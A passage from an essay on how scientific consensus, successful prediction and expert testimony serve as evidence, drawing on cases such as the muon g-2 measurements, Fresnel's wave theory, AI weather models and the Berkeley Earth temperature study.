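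Branch finds this unsatisfying. Vickers requires diverse perspectives but never defines them, and he would have to show that a community of men lacked them. Because his criteria only have to be sufficient, he can make them as strict as he likes, but a rule that excludes every awkward case in hindsight becomes less useful for judging new ones. His reply on continental drift is stronger than his reply on classical physics, because historians can point to the geologists who disagreed about drift, whereas for classical physics he mostly has to guess what a different community would have thought.

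### What a panel agrees to say

A consensus of this kind forms over years, as researchers find that they can rely on a claim in their own work. Geologists now take continental drift for granted when they study earthquakes or look for minerals. A committee, by contrast, puts together a statement because a government or the public needs an expert opinion. The New Atlantis, an American journal, follows the philosopher Stephen Turner in calling this kind of opinion a "consensus of scientists", as distinct from a "scientific consensus", which organises research in a field.

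Panels can be very useful, especially when a decision can't wait for research to settle. But members who negotiate a text have reasons to agree besides the evidence. In 1956 a panel of leading geneticists reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on the dangers of atomic radiation. They disagreed seriously about what doses were safe, but kept this out of the report. Miller, drawing on the work of the historian and philosopher John Beatty, writes that they feared physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and that they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. By Goldman's test, readers could learn very little from the panel's unanimity, because it might well have presented a united front whatever the truth was.

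Vague language can produce the same effect without any concealment. Delegates to a United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994 agreed on a text that used terms such as "reproductive rights", which different governments could interpret in different ways. The delegates could act together, but they had not agreed on a single claim that could be true or false. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, reduces this problem by attaching levels of confidence to many of its statements. But one of the panel's authors has asked where "very high confidence" ends and "established fact" begins, and Vickers points out that the panel's authors settle this by shared intuition.

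Some scientists claimed a consensus about the origin of Covid-19 within weeks of the virus's discovery. In February 2020, 27 of them wrote in *The Lancet* that experts "overwhelmingly conclude" that it had a natural origin, and condemned other explanations as conspiracy theories. That same month, the US National Academies told the White House that scientists needed more genetic data to determine where the virus came from. *The New Atlantis* reports that Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* letter, did not disclose that his organisation had supported research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory that some people suspected was the source of the virus.

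The claim fails as evidence of consensus whatever the true origin turns out to be. When it was made, no official investigation had taken place, nobody had identified an intermediate animal host, and data on the earliest cases were not available. Genetic analyses did favour a natural origin, and scientists could reasonably say so, but an early majority opinion based on little evidence can't rule out the alternative. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* later surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. A clear majority thought a natural origin more likely, but about a fifth favoured a research-related accident, which left opinion well short of a consensus.

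In a 2025 editorial, Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, suggested dropping the term "scientific consensus" because people confuse these kinds of agreement. He thought the public takes "consensus" to mean the result of an opinion poll, while scientists mean that independent lines of research have led to the same conclusion. Thorp preferred "convergence of evidence". He also cited the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who notes that opponents can discredit an appeal to consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree.

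In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, John Hawks doubts that a new term would help. Researchers in one field often share teachers, funders and reviewers, and they choose their tests in similar ways. Their evidence may converge because of these shared influences, which is the same problem as with correlated judges. Hawks prefers the nineteenth-century word "consilience", which means agreement between kinds of evidence from quite different fields. Darwin achieved this by drawing on animal breeding, geology and the distribution of species.

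Thorp is right that the evidence matters more than how many experts agree, and Miller's conditions support him. But talking about "convergence of evidence" doesn't let outsiders see the convergence for themselves. They still have to ask the experts whether the evidence converges, and how many of them think so. Whether hearing the answer changes people's minds is a separate question, about communication.

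### What dissent does

Solomon thinks scientists should usually disagree. If two rival theories have each explained or predicted things that the other can't, some researchers should work on each, roughly in proportion to its successes. A consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which she thinks is rare. Her view fits continental drift well. Holmes and du Toit kept working on a theory that most of their colleagues had dismissed, and without people like them geologists might have taken even longer to accept it.

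Agreement among most experts is also better evidence for a claim when critics have been free to attack it and have looked hard for mistakes. The OPERA collaboration asked for this kind of criticism when it published its neutrino result, which turned out to be wrong.

But no field can answer every critic. Physics journals publish neither new theories in which the sun goes round the Earth nor refutations of them. The New Atlantis defends this gatekeeping because researchers who had to re-establish every old result would never get to new ones. The drawback is that editors will occasionally turn away someone who is right, and outsiders can't easily tell such a person from a crank.

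Companies have taken advantage of this. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson stated that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies could not show that smoking was safe, but they only needed the public to think that scientists were still undecided. The historian Naomi Oreskes helped popularise the name "merchants of doubt" for people who use this method, which can include funding studies that contradict mainstream results and promoting scientists who reject those results. A small minority of scientists is enough for this, because even if only 3% of 10,000 scientists reject a claim, there are 300 who could argue against it in televised debates.

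Goldman's test applies to dissent as well as to agreement. A tobacco company would have looked for scientists to question the link between smoking and cancer whether or not the link was real, so its success in finding some is almost no evidence either way. This doesn't show that their data were wrong, and anyone competent to check the data should still do so. A person who can't check has good reason to give more weight to critics who had nothing to gain, or who persuaded colleagues with no stake in the question.

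Marshall and Warren persuaded their colleagues. Other doctors could look for the bacteria in their own patients and found that ulcers were much less likely to return after antibiotics. In 1994, ten years after Marshall's experiment on himself, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the infection.

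## What successful prediction and working technology show

Doctors who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers could test Marshall and Warren's claim on their own patients, without following the reasoning behind it. Predictions help outsiders in the same way, because people usually need much less training to see whether a prediction came true than to understand why anyone made it.

In 1715 the astronomer Edmond Halley published a map of the path the Moon's shadow would take across England during a coming eclipse, and asked people along the path to time the darkness. He had used Newton's theory of gravity, which few of his readers could follow, but anyone with a good clock could confirm that he was right to within about four minutes.

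Predicting eclipses was not enough to confirm Newton's theory. Babylonian astronomers had predicted them some two thousand years earlier without knowing anything about gravity, because they had noticed that eclipses recur after 18 years and about 11 days. A successful prediction is evidence that a method works, but whether it is also evidence for the explanation behind the method depends on the kind of success.

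### From fitting data to building satellites

Fitting data that a theorist already has is the weakest kind of success. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through almost any ten points, so a perfect fit may show only that the curve is flexible.

A novel prediction is stronger evidence for a theory than a result the theory was adjusted to fit, because nobody could have adjusted the theory to produce it. It can be about something already observed. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's theory of gravity gave this figure in 1915, and it had no adjustable number that he could have used to force the result.

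Control is even stronger evidence about causes than prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up doesn't prevent it. Someone who can change one thing by changing another has ruled out many cases like this, where one thing predicts another without causing it. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that physicists' best reason to believe in electrons is that they use them as tools to study other things, such as by firing a beam of electrons at a target.

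Technology gives control even to people who ignore or reject the theory behind it. Each satellite in the Global Positioning System (GPS) carries an atomic clock. According to relativity, the clock should gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, long enough for light to travel more than 11 kilometres. Some of the system's planners doubted that the effect was real, so a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction that engineers could switch on later. With the correction off, its clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with the 446.5 that relativity predicted. GPS satellites now apply the correction, so the system also works for drivers who reject relativity.

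Outsiders can check working technology more easily than the other successes, but it is often the weakest evidence for which theory is right. Sailors can still find their position by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The 1977 test was much more informative about relativity than a working phone is, because the engineers compared a specific predicted number with a measurement.

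### The electron to twelve digits

The most precise comparison of this kind concerns the electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. Physicists describe the magnet's strength with a number called g/2. An equation that Paul Dirac published in 1928 implies that g/2 is exactly 1. Quantum theory adds small corrections, because other particles constantly appear and vanish around the electron. Physicists calculate most of these corrections as a series:

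g/2 = 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ + …

Here α, the fine-structure constant, measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. Julian Schwinger calculated in the 1940s that C₂ is one half, which gives a g/2 of about 1.0011614. He already knew of experiments suggesting that Dirac's value was slightly too low, so this first correction was not a pure prediction. The later terms are more impressive. Theorists have calculated five terms in all, and the fifth required computers to evaluate more than 12,000 separate contributions.

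To measure g/2, Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, held a single electron in a magnetic field at a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. The electron circled about 149 billion times a second. The direction of its magnetism turned slightly faster, by about 173 million turns a second. The ratio of the two gives the correction to Dirac's value:

g/2 = 1 + 173 million / 149 billion ≈ 1.00116

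The strength of the magnetic field cancels out because it affects both rates in the same proportion. The team measured the rates far more precisely than these rounded figures, and did not compare its results with earlier measurements or predictions while it worked.

| | g/2 |
|---|---|
| Measured | 1.001 159 652 180 59 |
| Predicted, using α measured with rubidium atoms | 1.001 159 652 180 25 |
| Predicted, using α measured with caesium atoms | 1.001 159 652 181 61 |

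The measurement is uncertain by 13 in the last two digits. Theorists can't calculate α, so they have to take it from other experiments. The two best measurements of α, made in Paris and Berkeley, disagree by 5.5 sigma, so there are two predictions. Until somebody explains the disagreement, Fan and colleagues can say only that theory and measurement agree to about one part in a trillion, which is like predicting the distance to the Moon to within half a millimetre. Their measurement is precise enough for a test ten times as strict.

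Physicists could avoid the disagreement by assuming that the theory is right and calculating α from the measured g/2. This gives a very precise value of α, but the measurement can then no longer test the theory.

The comparison also depends on the work of only a few people. When the measurement appeared, two calculations of the fifth term differed slightly and nobody knew why. The previous best measurement, from 2008, came from the same research programme at a different university. The two measurements agree, but Fan and colleagues advise against averaging them because the methods are so similar that they may share errors.

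### The muon and the prediction that moved

The muon is similar to the electron but has about 207 times its mass. Unknown heavy particles would typically disturb the muon's magnetism some 40,000 times as much as the electron's, so physicists have long hoped to find signs of them in the muon. They usually report the muon's anomaly, a, which is g/2 minus 1.

About twenty years ago, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the muon's anomalous magnetic moment and got a value more than three sigma above the one theorists calculated from the Standard Model. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gave a prediction that the theorists had agreed on. The next year, a new experiment at Fermilab confirmed the Brookhaven measurement, and the combined results were 4.2 sigma above the prediction.

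The Fermilab team sent muons round a magnetic ring 14 metres across. Muons decay into positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, and the number of high-energy positrons rises and falls as the muons' magnetism turns. Five groups analysed this rise and fall, each with a different unknown offset added to its data. Physicists outside the collaboration had also set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency. Shortly before the end, the groups compared their work and found minor problems in two of the analyses, which shifted the results by a few parts per billion.

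*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reported the final result in June 2025. The result agreed with the earlier measurements and was more than four times as precise as Brookhaven's. A week earlier, theorists had published a new prediction that moved most of the way from the previous prediction to the measured value.

| | Anomaly, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty |
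|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurement, world average, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The measurement now exceeds the prediction by 38 units, with an uncertainty of 63, so there is no sign of a conflict. If theorists had kept the 2020 prediction, the gap would have been about 5.8 sigma, large enough to claim a discovery.

Between 2020 and 2025, theorists changed how they calculated one consequence of the Standard Model, but not the model itself. A photon near the muon can briefly turn into quarks, which interact through the strong nuclear force. This effect supplies only about 0.006% of the anomaly but almost all of the uncertainty, because the equations of the strong force are very hard to solve. In 2020 theorists estimated the effect from experiments that collide electrons and positrons to produce particles made of quarks,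 most importantly pairs of pions. Lattice QCD could calculate it directly, using supercomputers to solve the equations on a grid of points in space and time, but most lattice results were still too imprecise.

Then the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) completed a lattice calculation with an uncertainty below 1%. As Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) recall in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, the group was surprised to get a value well above the older estimate and close to the muon experiments' results. Other lattice groups later got similar values. In 2023 the Russian experiment CMD-3 also measured more pion pairs than earlier collider experiments had. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, concluded that the collider experiments now disagreed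 too much to average and that there was no scientific reason to discard any of them, so they based the new prediction on lattice calculations.

The lattice groups already knew the Brookhaven result, but they are unlikely to have adjusted their prediction towards it, deliberately or unconsciously. In its 2024 update, BMW multiplied its data by random numbers that the researchers didn't know, and removed them only when the analysis was final and the paper nearly written. Other groups represented quarks on the grid in different ways and got compatible answers.

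The agreement is still a weaker test than it appears. The new prediction's uncertainty is larger than the one stated for the old prediction, and more than four times that of the measurement. An unknown particle that added 100 units to the anomaly would fit the figures almost as well as no new particle. Stokes and colleagues have since combined lattice results with collider data from an energy range where the experiments agree. Their prediction is more precise and lies only 0.5 sigma from the measurement.

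Nobody has explained why the older estimates came out differently. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) describes the old calculations as apparently valid, so something may have gone wrong in the collider experiments behind them. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) reports a lattice calculation of a smaller, related effect that disagrees with the collider data by 4.6 sigma when CMD-3 is left out.

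The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out more than a century ago that an experiment always tests a theory together with the instruments, the calculation and every other result that the calculation uses. In 2021 an outsider could see that the muon measurement differed from the prediction, but only specialists could judge whether the fault was in the Standard Model, the Fermilab ring or a collider in another country. Anyone who hopes to rely on predictions instead of experts has to ask who calculated them. A wrong eclipse prediction would soon be obvious in the sky, but several groups had to use supercomputers to find out that the agreed muon prediction was unreliable.

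### From success to truth

Many philosophers think a theory could hardly keep making accurate novel predictions unless it were at least roughly true. Hilary Putnam, who gave this argument its classic form, called scientific realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine). Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* describes realism as the view that science aims at the truth and sometimes reaches it.

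Bas van Fraassen, a prominent critic of realism, offered another explanation of success. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones that remain have done well. This explains why current theories have good records, but not why a particular theory goes on to succeed at something new.

Colin Howson made a different objection, that the argument ignores how many false theories there are. Suppose that one candidate theory in a thousand is true, that true theories always pass a certain test, and that false ones pass it one time in a hundred. Out of 1,000 theories, the true one and about ten false ones will pass, so a theory that passes has only a 9% chance of being true. If it also passes a second, unrelated test of the same difficulty, the chance rises to 91%. Several unrelated striking predictions can therefore be strong evidence for a theory when they succeed, even though one alone may be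 weak evidence. We don't know these odds for real theories, so the calculation only illustrates the reasoning.

The better-known objection is historical. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed theories that were successful in their day even though the things they described do not exist. Astronomers explained the motions of the planets by crystal spheres that carried them. Chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists treated heat as a fluid called caloric. Laudan said he could extend the list ad nauseam.

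The list shows that success doesn't guarantee truth. Some philosophers go further and infer that today's successful theories are probably false too. John Norton objects in *Realism* that this inference discounts the evidence for every present theory without examining it. The theories on the list also succeeded in very different ways. Physicians who believed that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids could explain almost any case after the fact, but they predicted little that was new. The failure of their theory is no reason to doubt one whose predictions match a measurement to twelve digits.

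Augustin Fresnel's theory of light is a harder case for realists, because it made a famous novel prediction but was wrong about what light is. In 1818 Fresnel submitted an account of how light spreads round obstacles to a competition at the French Academy of Sciences. He treated each point on a wave of light as the source of a new small wave, and added these waves together so that crests reinforced crests and cancelled troughs.

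One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge would arrive there in step and reinforce each other. This result seemed absurd, but another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot. At least one astronomer had reported such a spot in the previous century, but Fresnel had not used the report, so the prediction still counts as novel.

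Fresnel thought light waves were vibrations in the ether, an elastic substance that filled all space. Physicists no longer believe the ether exists. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields, and after Einstein's work of 1905 most physicists gave up the idea that these fields need a material to carry them.

But much of Fresnel's theory survived. In the 1820s he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. For light that strikes glass head-on from air, they give

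R = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where R is the share reflected and n measures how strongly the glass slows light. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so R is (0.5/2.5)², or 4%. Maxwell's theory gives exactly the same equations.

Many realists conclude that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped produce it. John Worrall argued in 1989 that Fresnel had found the right mathematical structure but was wrong about the nature of light. Stathis Psillos thinks Fresnel was right about more than structure, including that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel.

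Critics answer that people can pick out the useful parts only with hindsight. Maxwell wrote that a material substance, the ether, undoubtedly filled the space between the planets. If he couldn't see that his theory didn't need the ether, physicists today may be just as wrong about which of their assumptions matter.

This is a serious difficulty, but the realists' reply still has some use, because anyone can check which assumptions a calculation uses. Poisson needed to know how waves add up, but not what the ether was made of or how stiff it was. A careful reader in 1819 could have concluded that the bright spot was good evidence for waves and very little evidence for any particular ether. That reader might still have thought, as Maxwell later did, that waves need some material to travel in, but the spot could not have settled that.

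By the same check, the prediction of the electron's magnetism, the Standard Model's most precise success, is almost no evidence for the Higgs boson. Nearly all of the calculated value comes from electromagnetism. The weak nuclear force, which the Higgs field helps to explain, contributes only about 0.03 parts in a trillion, less than the measurement's uncertainty of 0.13 parts in a trillion, so physicists had to discover the Higgs boson in another way.

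### Predicting without understanding

In the second century, Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by supposing that each moves round a small circle whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger one. His tables were usually accurate to within a degree or two, and astronomers relied on his methods for about 1,400 years. But he chose the sizes and speeds of the circles to fit the observations. To get the Moon's direction right, he gave it a path that brought it almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. The Moon should then sometimes have looked nearly twice as wide, but it plainly didn't. This mistake did not matter to users of the tables, who needed to know where in the sky the Moon would be.

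Doctors have often used a treatment successfully before they understood how it worked. In 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, publicly used ether vapour (unrelated to Fresnel's ether) to make a patient unconscious for an operation. Around 1900, researchers found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. That rule predicted the strength of many new anaesthetics and suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later researchers found exceptions to the rule and evidence that many anaesthetics act on proteins instead.

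Lithium came into modern psychiatry through a mistake. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the urine of manic patients caused their illness. To test this on guinea pigs he needed a soluble salt, and he chose one containing lithium. The animals became calm, perhaps because the dose was making them ill. Cade then gave lithium to patients, several of whom improved greatly. Doctors still can't reliably tell in advance whom it will help, and they have to monitor its level in the blood because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one.

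AI systems now make predictions of this kind on a very large scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its amino acids. According to Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist*, its developers trained it on more than 150,000 protein structures that other scientists had determined experimentally. In 2020, the organisers of a contest tested novel prediction under strict conditions by giving teams the sequences of proteins whose structures were not yet public. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and scores above 90 are considered roughly as accurate as experiments.

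Biologists understand some of the reasons AlphaFold predicts protein shapes well. If two parts far apart on a protein's chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they are probably in contact in the folded shape, and AlphaFold uses such patterns. It does less well with proteins that have few known relatives. It also predicts only the finished shape and doesn't show how the chain folds into it, a process scientists had been trying to explain for decades.

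Weather forecasters traditionally use computers to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. AI models learn from decades of past weather instead. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model had beaten the leading physics-based system for forecasts up to 15 days ahead on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which operates that system, began running its own AI model alongside it in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, another Google DeepMind model had about half the error of the main American physics-based model in predicting storm positions five days ahead, according to preliminary figures.

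These models still depend on physics. They learn from a record of past weather made by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places where nobody took a measurement. They may also fail in conditions unlike any in that record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun of the University of Chicago and colleagues removed all the strongest hurricanes from the data used to train an AI weather model. When they tested the model on hurricanes of the highest category, it predicted storms that were much too weak. It did better if its training data included equally strong storms from a different ocean.

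### Whether reliability is enough

In *After science* (2025), Evans and Duede argue that people's ability to control nature is beginning to exceed their understanding of it, and in some cases may not require understanding. In their account, curiosity used to lead scientists to understand more, and better control often followed. If algorithms provide that control directly, scientists may become less curious and stop looking for new questions.

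The history of medicine only partly supports this worry. Surgeons began using anaesthetics in 1846 without knowing how they worked, and researchers have kept investigating the question ever since, even though surgeons could manage without an answer. The difference now may be the number of unexplained results, since researchers can't study millions of predictions as closely as they could study a few drugs over a century.

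Heidari and Mohseni discuss an opposing argument by Ortmann that people need only established reliability to rely on an AI system. They also consider the harm that insisting on more could do, since patients could die while scientists worked out why an effective drug worked. They accept that doctors should use a treatment that has passed its trials, and ask only that scientists record it as verified but not yet understood and make explaining it a priority. They also allow that speed may matter more than understanding in an extreme emergency.

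But they answer Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for science, because understanding is one of the aims of science. They also argue, on practical grounds, that people who understand a method can better foresee and correct its failures. Slime Mold Time Mold's *What Makes a Mature Science* explains why with an example from Dwarf Fortress, a computer game that simulates its world in great detail. After an update added taverns, a player reported dead cats. The cats had walked through spilt beer, licked their paws clean and died of alcohol poisoning. Nobody had planned this, but it followed from the game's rules, which the developer could use to trace the cause. Nobody could have predicted the deaths from a record of how often cats had died before, because there had been no taverns.

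Weather forecasters face the same problem if the climate produces storms stronger than any in their records. They have some reason to trust a physics-based model of such a storm, because the equations for moving air still apply. But the model may get the storm wrong, since it contains approximations that its designers adjusted to past weather.

Training and monitoring can also protect against failure, even when understanding is incomplete. Deaths from anaesthesia fell greatly in the second half of the twentieth century, mainly because hospitals trained specialists better and began to monitor patients' oxygen and breathing continuously. Doctors could notice that a patient had stopped breathing without knowing how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Even expert understanding doesn't guarantee against failure. The theorists who agreed on the muon prediction in 2020 understood the Standard Model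 as well as anyone.

Reliability is therefore a good enough reason to use a method under conditions like those in which people have tested it. It is harder to know when conditions have changed in a way that matters. Sun and colleagues found a weakness in their weather model by withholding the strongest storms from its training data, without explaining how the model worked. But they had to know enough about hurricanes to decide which storms to withhold.

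## How people outside a field decide whom to believe

Sun and colleagues could test a weather model because they knew a lot about hurricanes, but a family deciding whether to leave the coast before a storm usually has only the forecasters' word to go on. Hardwig argues that a rational layperson in this position should defer to the experts, although Kant and many later philosophers have told people to think for themselves.

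A layperson who defers to experts can still raise an objection, and may even hit on a serious one, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is serious. If the experts dismiss it, the layperson may have to accept that it was a bad objection even though it still seems good. Hardwig applies this even to patients whose doctors disagree. They should not read up on the illness and then diagnose themselves, because even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than theirs.

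Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering up for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because a physicist who suspects a colleague of bias can check the colleague's argument.

Deference therefore works only if the expert deserves it. Trust is people's attitude towards an expert, while trustworthiness depends on the expert's competence and honesty. Either can exist without the other. Physicists trusted Schön while he was inventing data, and most doctors at first did not trust Marshall, who was right about ulcers. Watson (2025) defends this distinction in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* against philosophers who think experts have authority only if the public trusts them. Watson's example is Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

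Deferring to experts is hardest when they disagree. In September 2021, the UK's vaccine committee declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it was too uncertain about their safety. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already recommended them. Watson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement when specialists disagree about the facts like this. The British government approved the vaccinations a few days later, but its decision also took into account the harm of missing school. Even parents who suspended judgement about safety still had to decide whether to vaccinate their children.

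### Five kinds of evidence in one dispute

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their standing among experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. A dispute over global temperatures shows how each can help or mislead.

In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller set up a project called Berkeley Earth to check whether the land had warmed as much as climate scientists said. Critics argued that many weather stations were badly placed or too close to growing cities, and Muller shared some of these doubts. His team analysed records from more than 36,000 stations. In October 2011 it reported that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the 1950s, much as earlier studies had found. The next year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause. Anthony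 Watts, a former television weather presenter who ran a popular blog for critics of climate science, had promised to accept the results even if they proved him wrong. When they came out, he rejected them, objecting that the team had analysed the wrong period and announced its results before peer review.

A reader who knows no climate science can't directly assess the arguments of Muller's team, which depend on statistical methods for joining thousands of incomplete records. But Goldman thinks a layperson can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. Muller's team compared all its stations with those far from any city and found no less warming at the rural ones. A critic who kept blaming cities for the measured warming without mentioning this comparison would look like the weaker expert.

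Judging experts by how they debate favours people who argue well. At a public debate in New York in 2007, three climate scientists opposed the motion that global warming is not a crisis. The other side, which included the novelist Michael Crichton, raised the audience's support for the motion from 30% to 46%. Levy (2024) warns in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will usually outshine a real expert who lacks the same skill. Clark points out in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* that audiences may also underrate experts who have an accent or are not native speakers of English.

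Muller's agreement with climate scientists was valuable by Goldman's test, because he would have been less likely to agree if the land had not warmed. Suppose he had a 90% chance of confirming the warming if it was real and a 20% chance if it was not. His confirmation would then multiply the odds of warming by 4.5. Agreement from a scientist who would have endorsed the warming whatever the records showed would not change the odds.

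Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that opinions which depend on each other can sometimes add evidence. For example, a follower's opinion may count if the follower chose carefully whom to follow, since that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

A large number of signatures can also mislead. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed a petition denying that there was convincing evidence of greenhouse gases causing dangerous warming. Its organisers listed only 39 of them under climatology. Critics of climate science who accept that most specialists disagree with them often attribute the specialists' agreement to groupthink. Levy argues that a layperson can't assess this charge, because all scientists have to rely on each other and it takes knowledge of a particular field to tell when its members do so too much.

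An expert's **standing** among other experts, including formal credentials, is easier to look up but can be misleading. Frederick Seitz, who wrote a letter supporting the petition, was a distinguished physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, but not a climate scientist. Muller was also mainly a physicist, and his project's main paper on land temperatures appeared in the first issue of a little-known journal. A reader who judged by credentials and journals alone could have dismissed Berkeley Earth for much the same reasons as the petition.

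As evidence about **interests**, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. By this standard Berkeley Earth looked suspect, because one of its largest donations came from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refined oil. But its result went against the donor's apparent interest, which made it more convincing. Levy objects that climate scientists also have interests, such as grants and prestige, and that laypeople can't tell how much these distort their work. That is generally true, but laypeople can see that an oil refiner would probably have preferred a different answer from Muller.

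Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts could judge when they made it, as Halley's readers did when they timed the eclipse. Climate science has a fairly good record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues reported in 2019 that 10 of 17 projections published since 1970 had matched the warming that followed, and that 14 had once they allowed for differences between the emissions and other influences that modellers expected and those that occurred. This adjustment is reasonable, because climate models aren't meant to predict how much coal people will burn, but laypeople can't check it and critics can call it an excuse. Levy adds that disputes usually end when laypeople can easily read the track record, so in most of those that persist, the record itself is in question.

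Goldman concludes that laypeople can seldom look up the records of the particular experts they are judging, and that jurors cannot. But if laypeople can verify that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

### Honesty and willingness to answer critics

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. Citizens have to judge policies that depend on science they can't follow. Anderson argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can work out whom to believe by asking whether a person has the right expertise, is honest, and responds to criticism.

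Anderson proposes ranking people by expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field, those who regularly publish in it, and finally the field's leaders. Most of the people who signed the petition would rank near the bottom, despite their degrees.

Signs of dishonesty include faked data, cherry-picked statistics, quotations taken out of context and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. Anderson also distrusts people who avoid accountability to other experts, for example by refusing without good reason to share data, going to the press before presenting their case to specialists, or repeating a claim after somebody has refuted it.

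Anderson illustrates the last of these with an imaginary argument about evolution. A critic says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The critic repeats that no such fossils exist, and a layperson who has never heard of these animals can see that the critic has not answered the palaeontologist.

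But this test catches only crude evasion. Anderson imagines the critic replying instead that two of the animals were reptiles. This has the form of a real answer, and a layperson might not know that it is false. Watts gave reasons for rejecting Muller's results, so he would pass this test too. Muller would do worse on another test, because his team announced its results before peer review.

Climate scientists with much stronger credentials have also failed one of Anderson's tests. In 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails taken without permission from the climate research unit at the University of East Anglia in England. An independent review found the scientists honest and rigorous but criticised them for not being open enough, including when responding to requests for information. Anderson would not let a few such lapses outweigh a consensus of otherwise trustworthy experts. This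 is sensible, but someone who already suspects the whole field may take each lapse as confirmation.

This is why Levy thinks such criteria can't do what Goldman and Anderson want. People already use them, but mainly to extend trust from sources they accept to new ones. A professor's title will impress someone who trusts universities, while someone who thinks universities are corrupt may prefer a professor who has fallen out with them. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a study in seven European countries, offers some support for this. People who trusted scientists and people who didn't both appealed to evidence when explaining their attitudes.

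Levy compares laypeople who choose between experts with "epistemic trespassers", specialists who judge questions outside their field. A virologist, for example, may have no special ability to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Levy argues that if specialists are unreliable outside their fields, laypeople will be no better.

Levy is probably right about people who start by distrusting every institution that could vouch for an expert, but seems too pessimistic about people who are merely undecided. An undecided person who learns how few of the petition's signers were climatologists should give it less weight. That person has to assume that climatologists know more about the climate than dentists or engineers do, but most people already believe something like this.

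### Judging a whole group

Goldman and Anderson write mostly about individual experts, but most scientific results come from groups. Clark rejects the obvious approach of assessing every member. The ATLAS paper on the Higgs boson has nearly 3,000 authors, too many for anyone to check, and a group's reliability depends on more than its members' separate qualities. For example, an overly cautious person and one who takes too many risks may work well together.

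Judging a group only by its leader is easier but can go badly wrong. An honest and competent leader may fail to notice that an important member is corrupt. A spokesperson can report a group's conclusions accurately even if the group reached them carelessly.

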